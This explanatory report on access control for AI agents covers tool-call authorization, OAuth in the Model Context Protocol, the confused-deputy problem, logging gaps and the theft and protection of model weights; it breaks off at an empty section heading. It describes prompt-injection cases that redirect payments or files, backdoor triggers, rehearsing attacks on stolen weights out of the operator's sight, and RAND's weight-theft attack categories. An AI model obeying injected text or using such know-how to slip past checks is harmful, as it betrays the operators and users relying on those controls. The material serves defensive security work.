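# Stolen Weights, Leaked System Prompts and the Limits of Access Control for AI Agents

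## The parts of an AI agent and the controls on its access

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A company might use one to answer customers, change program code, or draw up a report from internal records and send it to a client. Such work requires access to files, databases and outside services. The company limits that access much as it limits an employee's, with an account and a list of permitted operations. Within those limits, the agent's actions depend on the model's weights (the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, determine how it turns input into output), its system prompt (the operator's instructions, placed before the user's input, that set its role, rules and tools), and any other text in the model's input when it chooses an action. An attacker who obtains any of these learns something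 about the agent's behaviour, or gains some influence over it, without changing the agent's permissions.

### One request through an agent

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records, have it reviewed, and deliver it to a named recipient. Even the first step involves several programs.

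The harness, the ordinary software around the model, starts by assembling the context, which is everything the model reads when it chooses its next step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a list that holds instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current working directory and, finally, the user's message. Each message has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). The provider's server arranges the list into a prompt and converts it into a single sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text, which the model then reads.

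The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. In the report example, the request might name a database search and give the client's name and a date range as arguments. The request is only text in a fixed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says "The model never runs anything on its own", so another program must read the request and perform the operation. That program usually belongs to the application's developer, but for a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the operation on its own servers.

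The request becomes a real operation at the tool boundary, which makes that the natural place for a check. The authorisation layer, the software that decides whether a given identity may carry out a requested action, runs there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simple version. Its administrators and users write rules that deny a tool call, allow it, or make the program ask a person first. The program checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that the program, not the model, enforces the rules, and that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries but "don't change what Claude Code allows".

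If the call passes, the tool runs, and the harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, and Codex resends the whole history with each one because it does not rely on the server to store anything between requests. The harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute only when the history grows too long. A sentence in a record that the agent fetched at the third step may therefore still be in the model's context at the fortieth.

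The assistant in the report example repeats this loop many times and crosses several boundaries. It needs access to the source to read a record. If it processes the records with a hosted service instead of locally, it discloses them to that service, which requires a separate permission. Passing the draft to a reviewing agent brings in another party, and the final delivery releases information outside the organisation. Zhou and Zhang note that a valid permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, and that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

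### Weights, system prompt and working context

The weights contain the model's general abilities and tendencies, including its tendency to refuse some requests and comply with others. They normally contain nothing about a particular company's task, and they contain no permissions. One set of weights can serve thousands of customers whose agents have different identities and rights. If the developer keeps a model closed, the weights are stored on the servers that run it, and neither the customer nor the customer's harness receives them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, advises developers to encrypt weights in storage and in transit, keep them on secure servers and off local devices, and restrict access by role. With these controls, a limited group of staff can read the weights. Anyone can read the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes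 them.

The system prompt is far smaller, often a few pages of plain language, and is specific to the product. It is stored in the operator's code or configuration, and the harness sends it to the model with every call. Its secrecy varies widely. The model-specific instructions for Codex ship inside the program on each user's machine, and OpenAI also publishes them in the project's code repository. OpenAI's server controls only the system message at the very top of the prompt. Operators of customer-facing products more often keep the text on their own servers and show users only the replies. But because the model receives the full text each time, a single output could reveal even a hidden system prompt.

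The rest of the context is the working context, which consists of the conversation, retrieved documents, stored memory and the results of tool calls. It changes with each pass through the loop. The harness holds it during the session (on the user's computer, in the case of Codex) and sends it to the provider's servers whenever it queries the model. The user can normally see much of it, and the operator and the provider can see most or all of it. One exception is the record of the model's reasoning, which Codex receives partly in encrypted form, so the harness stores and returns text that only the server can decrypt.

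The developer makes the weights and the operator writes the system prompt, but anyone whose text the agent fetches contributes to the working context, including email senders, web page authors and tool owners. An outsider may therefore be able to add text to the working context without being able to read any of it.

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can run, inspect and alter the model privately, as often as the available hardware allows. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like an ordinary customer. Both terms refer only to the model, not to the rest of the agent. Reading a leaked system prompt therefore tells an attacker more about the agent but still leaves them with black-box access. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but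 may know nothing about the agents that companies have built on it.

### Who is acting, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is acting. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines authorisation as the process of determining whether a principal, meaning any person or program with its own identity, may perform an action on a resource. Agents complicate both because they act for somebody else. Zhou and Zhang distinguish four terms that people often conflate. Authority is all the resources a principal may reach and the effects it may produce, and a permission is one specific allowed operation. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation to proceed or widens the grant. In the report example, an employee might have authority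 over every client's records, grant the agent read access to one client's records, and approve the outgoing email personally.

Systems usually grant access by issuing an access token, a string of characters that a program sends with its requests. OAuth, the most widely used standard for such tokens, lets people give an application access to their data without giving it their password. The user logs in at an authorisation server and approves the access the application requests. The server then issues a token that represents the user's consent, its duration and its scope, which is the set of operations the token permits (such as reading files but not writing them). The application sends the token to the resource server, which holds the data and accepts or refuses the request.

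Ibrahim and Li point out that OAuth, despite its name (Open Authorization), mainly handles delegation. A scope limits what an application may do on a user's behalf, while the resource server holds the rules about what the user may do. They also argue that the standard fits agents poorly, because a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued and an agent can come up with actions nobody listed beforehand. Their proposal, like several newer designs, attaches conditions that software rechecks at each request.

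Two principles that predate language models by decades guide the design of such systems. Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. Complete mediation means checking every protected operation, so that no route to a resource bypasses the check.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because the permissions it needs depend on the plan it picks while working. An assistant that processes records locally needs no right to disclose them, but one that chooses a hosted service does. An agent with too few permissions stalls on legitimate work, while an attacker can use any it has in excess. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an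 agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the replies, and its project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

Complete mediation is difficult for a different reason, because one tool call can set off many operations, as the documentation of both coding agents shows. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the program recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends adding a sandbox, in which the operating system enforces the limit on shell commands and every process they start. The Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Even a strict rule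 can leave a resource open if some operations bypass the check, so an operator who wants complete mediation has to find out which operations each check covers as well as what the rule forbids.

### OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools and data sources. Its maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol release notes, 2026). The current specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the target date for the next one is 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol roadmap, 2026, last updated 16 November).

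The rules for access are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which assigns the OAuth roles as follows. The tool's server acts as the resource server, and the MCP client, the component on the agent's side that connects to it, acts as the application. A first contact goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The tool's server refuses it, tells the client where to find information about the authorisation server, and should also name the scope the request needs.
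2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server, and the user consents.
3. The client receives a token for that one tool server and attaches it to every later request.
4. The tool's server checks each token and must reject any that the authorisation server issued for a different service.
5. If the agent attempts something outside the token's scope, the tool's server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can go back to ask for more.

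Steps three and four provide complete mediation, but only for access to the tool server itself. The last step supports least privilege because an agent can start with a narrow scope and widen it only when a task requires more. The specification also forbids a tool server from passing the token it received to another service; the server must obtain a separate one. The July version removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained, and moved the name of the requested tool into the message header, where a gateway between the agent and the server can read it and authorise or block the call.

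The arrangement has gaps, some of them deliberate. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so the requirement Ibrahim and Li describe, to use OAuth 2.1, the latest draft of the standard, applies only to deployments that implement MCP's authorisation rules. Those rules cover connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A tool server that runs as a local process on the same machine should instead take its credentials from its environment. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes as coarse-grained compared with research systems that tie authority to particular operations. The maintainers concede in the roadmap that MCP authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", although the caller is increasingly a cloud program acting for an absent user. They add that existing servers rely on pasted API keys (fixed passwords for programs) and long-lived tokens.

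Even in a deployment that follows every rule, the tool's server checks only the request. It receives a token, a tool name and some arguments, but not the text that led the model to make the request.

### Prompt injection and three ways around a control

The text an agent reads can come from an attacker. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Ibrahim and Li give the typical case, a document with hidden instructions that cause an agent to send private data out. Agents are vulnerable to this because the harness puts the system prompt, user message and fetched document into one sequence of tokens. Role labels indicate how much weight each part should have, but no program enforces that ranking. The model only learns to follow it in training, and does so imperfectly.

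Booth and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker addresses the agent, from indirect injection, where the text arrives inside something the agent fetches. They also separate preventing an injection from limiting the harm once one has succeeded, which is sensible because nobody can count on prevention. Agents should meet the standard Zhou and Zhang describe, in which fetched information may influence a decision without granting any authority. For example, a company directory may supply the address of the approved recipient, but a retrieved document may not approve a new one.

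People who worry that stolen weights or a leaked prompt would let an attacker "go around" access control may mean any of three different events.

A thief who holds the weights can run the model on private hardware without the original operator's harness, authorisation layer or monitoring, because those controls are not part of the weights. Access tokens are not part of the weights either, so the copy cannot read the company's records or send mail from its account. The thief gains the model's abilities and a private copy on which to study how the deployed version is likely to behave.

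An attacker might instead steer the deployed agent within its existing permissions, usually by influencing its choices through the working context. Each call carries a valid token and falls within scope, so the authorisation layer correctly approves it under its own rules. For example, the assistant with permission to read records and send email could send the finished report to the wrong person. Least privilege matters most in this case because the agent's permissions limit the damage. If the grant named the one approved recipient and the authorisation layer checked the address against it, the call would fail whatever the model had read.

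Finally, an attacker might find a credential in leaked text. If an operator pastes an API key into a system prompt, or a tool returns one in its results, anyone who obtains the text can use the key to call the service directly, without going through the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with stolen tokens "appear legitimate to resource servers", and it calls for secure storage and short-lived tokens. This is ordinary credential theft, and the usual precaution is to keep secrets out of any text the model reads. Codex does this with its own credential for the model provider. The harness puts the credential in the header of the web request, outside the prompt, so a leak of the prompt alone does not expose it.

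## What an authorisation check sees and what it misses

A tool's server receives a request but not the text that led to it. This explains most of what an attacker can and cannot gain by learning about the model. Some notation makes the argument easier to check.

### The agent and the check as functions

Write the agent's next action as

*a* = *M*(*w*, *s*, *c*)

where *w* is the weights, *s* the system prompt and *c* the working context. *M* stands for running the model and reading off the tool call it requests. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so strictly speaking *M* gives a probability for each possible action, and *a* is one draw.

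A conventional check computes

*G*(identity, *a*, resource, policy)

and answers allow or deny. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, writes out a function of this kind for the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking tool calls before they run. It takes in the tool call, a signed "passport" that lists the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and a set of rules. A rule for refunds, for instance, needs an amount, a currency and a reason code, and denies the call if the amount exceeds the passport's limit. The function returns a decision and a log entry. No model takes part in the evaluation, so the same inputs always give the same decision. Some checks also keep a running total, such as the day's spending, but that total is only a summary of earlier actions.

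Since *w*, *s* and *c* are not among the inputs to *G*, any two states of the agent that produce the same request get the same answer:

if *M*(*w*, *s*, *c*) = *M*(*w*′, *s*′, *c*′) = *a*, then *G* decides both cases alike.

An agent may make the same request whether it is following its user or a sentence in a malicious email. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, extends this point to the weights. Suppose somebody has trained a backdoor into a model, so that a trigger phrase makes it request a change to a payout account. A check that denies this request when an injected instruction causes it will also deny it when the backdoor does. This limits the damage but doesn't reveal that anyone has tampered with the weights.

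Let *A* be the set of actions that *G* allows for a given identity and policy. The definition of *A* does not refer to the model, so *A* is the same whether the attacker has read the system prompt, holds a full copy of the weights or knows nothing. Every effect that passes through the check belongs to *A*. But *M* alone determines which action in *A* the agent requests, and anything that changes *w*, *s* or *c* can change that choice without changing any permissions.

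The limit on effects holds only if mediation is complete and the attacker has no stolen credential with wider rights. Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance, because an injection that corrupts the request could then corrupt the policy too. *G* must also be correct. An early version of ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own check, accepted a payment whose amount was NaN (the special value for "not a number"), because a simple test of whether NaN exceeds a ceiling returns false. An attacker could find such a mistake by studying the check, but not by studying the weights.

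### An invented example with 50,000 permitted actions

A hypothetical office assistant has permission to send any of 1,000 files to any of 50 colleagues, which makes 50,000 possible pairs of file and recipient. When an employee asks it to send the draft budget to the head of finance, the task needs only one of those pairs. If the assistant behaves well, a test of its behaviour won't reveal the other 49,999, which is why Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to count the unauthorised effects that remain enabled as well as the behaviour observed.

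Suppose the system prompt leaks. The number of permitted pairs is still 50,000, and the attacker still cannot make the assistant send a file outside the thousand or send one to anyone outside the fifty. But the prompt may help the attacker write a document that steers the assistant towards a particular wrong pair. Say that one attempt in 1,000 worked before the leak and one in 50 works after it. If attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 tries has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once before the leak and 87% after. These odds are hypothetical, like the assistant, and only experiments can show how much a real leak changes them. *G* would give the same answers before and after the leak.

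The expected harm of one call is the sum, over every action *a* in *A*, of the probability of *a* times *h*(*a*), the harm that *a* does. The policy determines which actions are in the sum, while the weights, prompt and context determine their probabilities. Fixing the recipient in the assistant's grant cuts the 50,000 pairs to 1,000, and fixing the file as well leaves one. An attacker then gains very little by influencing the probabilities, at least for this tool.

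Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models on a benchmark of injected instructions, in which the harness blocked any real effect and counted only attempts. Twelve cheaper models, of the sort a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the unauthorised call in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for fifteen flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The choice of weights therefore greatly affects what an agent requests, but a check at the tool boundary would treat a given request from any of the 27 alike.

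Uchibeke varied the policy instead, in a public contest with a $5,000 bounty for talking an agent into forbidden actions. Attackers succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Uchibeke works for the company behind the Open Agent Passport, and the two groups were different people, but the contrast is what one would expect if the restrictive policy left the attackers' goal out of *A*.

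The figure of 50,000 also understates the check's weakness, because it counts single calls. In 1,000 calls the assistant could send every file in the folder to the same colleague, and each call would be valid. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information based on its original task. A cap on calls per hour would slow the assistant down, but it would not depend on what the employee asked for.

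### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. A confused deputy is a program whose valid authority someone else exploits for their own purpose. The term comes from a story that Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calls "nearly true". Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) with permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the billing file's name and supplied it. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

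The operating system's check worked as designed. The compiler, in Hardy's words, ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and its user's, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The user gained no new permission and only had to learn a file name to identify a harmful action the compiler could already perform. A leaked system prompt that names an agent's tools and data could reveal harmful actions in the same way.

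Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not have directed the compiler's output there. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this requirement end to end.

They also describe how the old failure might occur among agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text that asks for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that an email triggered the request.

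Hardy's compiler could be rewritten, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that the same is true of language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The advice is to design the system on the assumption that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

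Researchers disagree about how much the term covers, and this affects what a check could catch. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it only when the user lacks access to the resource and the agent has it. Its example is an employee who asks an agent to list everybody's salary, when only the agent may read the personnel database. A check can stop this without using the prompt, by testing the user's rights as well as the agent's. This definition does not fit the office assistant, because the employee there may be entitled to read all 1,000 files. A malicious document could still determine where one of them goes. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a broader formulation that does fit: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." But intention is not an input to *G*. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani,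 Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal account of what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. It related this to information-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted inputs should not influence trusted operations. To enforce that requirement, a check needs information about where the values in a request came from.

### Kinds of operation and particular operations

OAuth scopes make the gap between permission and purpose wider than it has to be. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A scope covers the operator. A bank can ask its customer whether the agent may make transfers, but the token does not record that the customer wanted one payment of $100 to Bob. If an injected instruction changes the recipient, the call still uses the same operator, so a check on scopes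 alone will pass it.

Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why finer scopes are not enough. First, combinations multiply: the office assistant would need 50,000 scopes, even ignoring the text of its messages. Second, amounts vary continuously, so scopes have to divide them into bands, and a scope for payments up to $500 would let an agent told to pay $100 pay $499. Third, some values do not exist yet when the user grants access, such as the amount to send when the instruction is to transfer a quarter of a future balance. An extension to OAuth lets an access request carry exact values, but the user then has to approve every call separately, and people who are asked for many approvals tend to turn on automatic approval.

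Sharma and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural. This seems right for an assistant that takes on arbitrary tasks, but it is too strong for an agent with one fixed job. If a payment agent should only pay one merchant, the operator can write that merchant's account number into the policy once, and checking the recipient's account number against it is enough.

Many agents lack even that. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three restrict which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool was on the agent's list and the account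 number was in the right format. Developers can add their own checks, so the finding applies to the defaults and not necessarily to what companies deploy.

A restriction can also be lost before the authorisation check. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly in its policy, but then issues a credential that grants general permission to "send mail". The mail service validates the credential correctly, but cannot determine which recipient or content the user approved. Surapani and colleagues list other information that a scope such as "email.send" omits, including the task and the person the agent is acting for.

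None of this requires an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) excludes prompt injection and stolen credentials and considers ordinary agents that share infrastructure. Each has a written record of the resources assigned to it, but its technical permissions extend beyond them. An agent can finish its work without touching another agent's resources, but no software prevents it from touching them. According to the paper, this gap exists because administrators set permissions coarsely and change them slowly, while assignments are detailed and may change by the hour. An attacker who steers an agent exploits these existing excess permissions.

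### Checks that read the request or trace the data

One objection is that *G* as written describes a simple check. Some better checks read the user's request and others track where data came from, so the claim that two states with the same request must get the same answer would be too sweeping.

The objection is correct as far as it goes. In the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, each server receives the task text with the user's signature, works out which call the task implies, and compares the agent's call with it. Values from other servers arrive with signatures that show how they were produced. CaMeL and Fides, two systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, follow data through the agent's work and restrict what untrusted data may influence. Booth and colleagues at NIST proposed work in the same direction, on recording the origin of prompts and data so that policies can use it. Checks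 of this kind compute something closer to

*G*′(identity, *a*, resource, policy, *t*, *p*)

where *t* is the user's request and *p* is a record of where the values in *a* came from. Both belong to the working context. Part of the system prompt can enter in a similar way, if the operator passes its rules to the check or if the record shows which text came from the system prompt.

With these inputs, *G*′ can answer identical requests differently. If the office assistant tries to send the budget to a certain colleague, *G*′ can allow the call when the employee named that colleague and deny it when the name came from a retrieved document. Specifying both the file and the recipient in effect reduces the 50,000 permitted pairs to one. But if the employee writes "send the relevant file to whoever needs it", the check has no basis for narrowing the choice and must either request clarification from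 the employee or leave the decision to the model.

Where a check runs also affects how much information it can use. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has the most information about the task but is the least able to enforce its decisions, because a call may reach the tool by another route. A check at the service that owns the data is hard to bypass, but it often receives only the identity of the credential's holder. They therefore recommend checks at several layers.

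None of these designs checks the agent's weights. Sharma and colleagues assume that the agent may be compromised, and write that its execution strategy "is not visible to the authorization layer". Their servers use a language model to translate the user's task into expected calls, but it is the server's own model, with different inputs and possibly different weights from the agent's. A check could include a label for *w*. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent's registered identity should record which model it runs, and that a change of model should be grounds for revoking its credentials. A reliable label would show that somebody had swapped the model, but not which permitted action the model is likely to choose.

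A check could run the agent's model a second time with a suspicious document removed, to see whether the request changes. The decision would then depend on *w* in a sense, but only through another of the model's outputs, and the same inputs would no longer always give the same decision. The check would also rely on a confusable deputy to supervise itself. Surapani and colleagues treat a model's output as an input to authorisation and never as the decision, which seems the safer rule.

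Having the weights doesn't make it easier for an attacker to pass an authorisation check based on the task. The attacker must still find a context in which the model picks a harmful action that fits the task and comes from approved sources. How many such actions exist depends on how precisely the user stated the task.

### What the logs record

Operators often rely on logs to discover what a check could not prevent. Each log entry in Uchibeke's design records the agent's identity, the tool, the parameters, the decision, the time and a cryptographic signature. If an injected document made the office assistant send a salary file to the wrong colleague, the entry would show the file, recipient and time, and mark the call as allowed. A legitimate delivery would produce the same kind of entry. An investigator already suspicious of the file or recipient could find the call, but nothing in the entry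 would raise that suspicion.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They regard a call with a valid credential but no such trail as more dangerous than an unauthenticated one, because it looks legitimate. A signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated some authority, but not that the person intended this particular use of it, since the model makes unrecorded choices between the delegation and the use. Booth and colleagues listed the logging of an agent's "actions and intent" among the questions on which NIST wanted advice.

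Fuller logs would narrow the gap. David C advises operators to record enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes. An investigator could then find the sentence in the document that redirected the file. But the log would also contain the system prompt, the working context and any personal data the agent has retrieved, which would make the log itself worth stealing.

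David C also points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls may give early warning. Stolen weights could remove that warning. In Uchibeke's design, the authorisation function outputs a log entry only when a call reaches it, and a copy of the model on a thief's own hardware makes no calls to the operator's check. The thief can refine an attack over thousands of attempts, and neither the operator's log nor the model provider's records of customer requests will show anything until the finished text reaches the deployed agent. The theft itself may leave traces on the servers that stored the weights, but those logs belong to the model's developer, and the companies whose agents run on the model would normally have no access to them.

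## How model weights are stolen, imitated and guarded

A thief needs a model's weights to rehearse an attack on a private copy. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of closed weights from a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models. This is weak evidence of safety, because copying weights leaves the original in place and a developer could miss the theft. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts also told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

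Weights are worth stealing because a thief can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens with a finished model. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

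### Leaks and intrusions on the public record

By 2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted them for anyone to download. In early 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model the company had shared with a customer had leaked. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's servers, because the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders.

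In spring 2026, a group of outsiders gained unauthorized black-box access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted, but did not obtain its weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they guessed where Anthropic hosted the model, using information from a breach at an outside contractor. Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source in March of that year did not expose any weights either, as Digital Applied, a company blog, points out.

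In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, adds that Cathedral ran the agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws within set rules. The agents reached meeting records, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

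Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, then turned to commercial tools that many companies use. The exposed data included some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, AI system code or weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

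Cathedral's draft report on the intrusion argues that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought that the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

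The assurance about the weights comes from Anthropic, but Cathedral's own list of what it reached does not include them. Moving from a sales tool to the servers that hold the weights would have taken further steps, which nobody has demonstrated. The Slack messages may matter more than they seem to. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the protection of the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. A rival who learned them could train a comparable model without copying the weights, although it would still need the data and computing power.

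### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to a set of weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether
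- attacks specific to AI
- gaining unusual access to data or networks, for instance by eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND lists 38 attack methods and reports that attackers have already used the vast majority of them in the real world. The list excludes prompt injection unless it causes a machine to run code, since steering a model does not normally let an attacker steal its weights.

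The researchers then estimated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from one to five. Eight of the vectors were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion and assume the target is an ordinary technology company with basic security, so they are a poor guide to how likely an attack on a particular developer is to succeed.

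The five classes of attacker define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system is at a given level if it can probably withstand the corresponding class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic encryption of weights |
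| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, encryption in use, four independent layers |
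| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A developer cannot reach a security level by excelling in one area. Better software security does not stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights, and an attacker can take them from a single poorly guarded backup even if the main copy is well protected.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

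### The SL5 standard and where developers stand

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security staff from AI developers and specialists from government, is trying to turn the highest level into a specification. It published a preliminary draft in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who might spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

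The draft places the whole network for developing and running protected models behind an air gap, with no connection to any outside network. Within that network, the weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave occupies a single building that follows construction rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Staff are vetted and monitored according to five tiers, and two people must authorise critical operations on the models.

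The Task Force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and other items that take years to obtain. The schedule looks tight because the draft's main use case is a developer close to fully automated AI research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. In *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk given the previous May, the Task Force's co-lead said the infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years and was already about three years late.

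The air gap also limits how much the standard can help companies that build agents. The draft allows no publicly accessible components on its network, on the view that the value of the most advanced models will come increasingly from use inside the developer. A model that answers millions of customers cannot run on such a network. RAND had already called for more research into serving customers at SL5, and Thiergart listed whether models could keep answering queries at that level as an open question. For now, an operator should assume that the weights behind its agent are less protected than the standard requires.

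It is hard to establish from outside how much weaker developers' security is. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal judgement, and Thiergart noted that the developers had not published the information. Thiergart also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which would fall short of RAND's benchmark for SL2. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote, less specifically, that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Neither estimate is an audit, and Thiergart's is 18 months old.

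### Fewer people and programs with access

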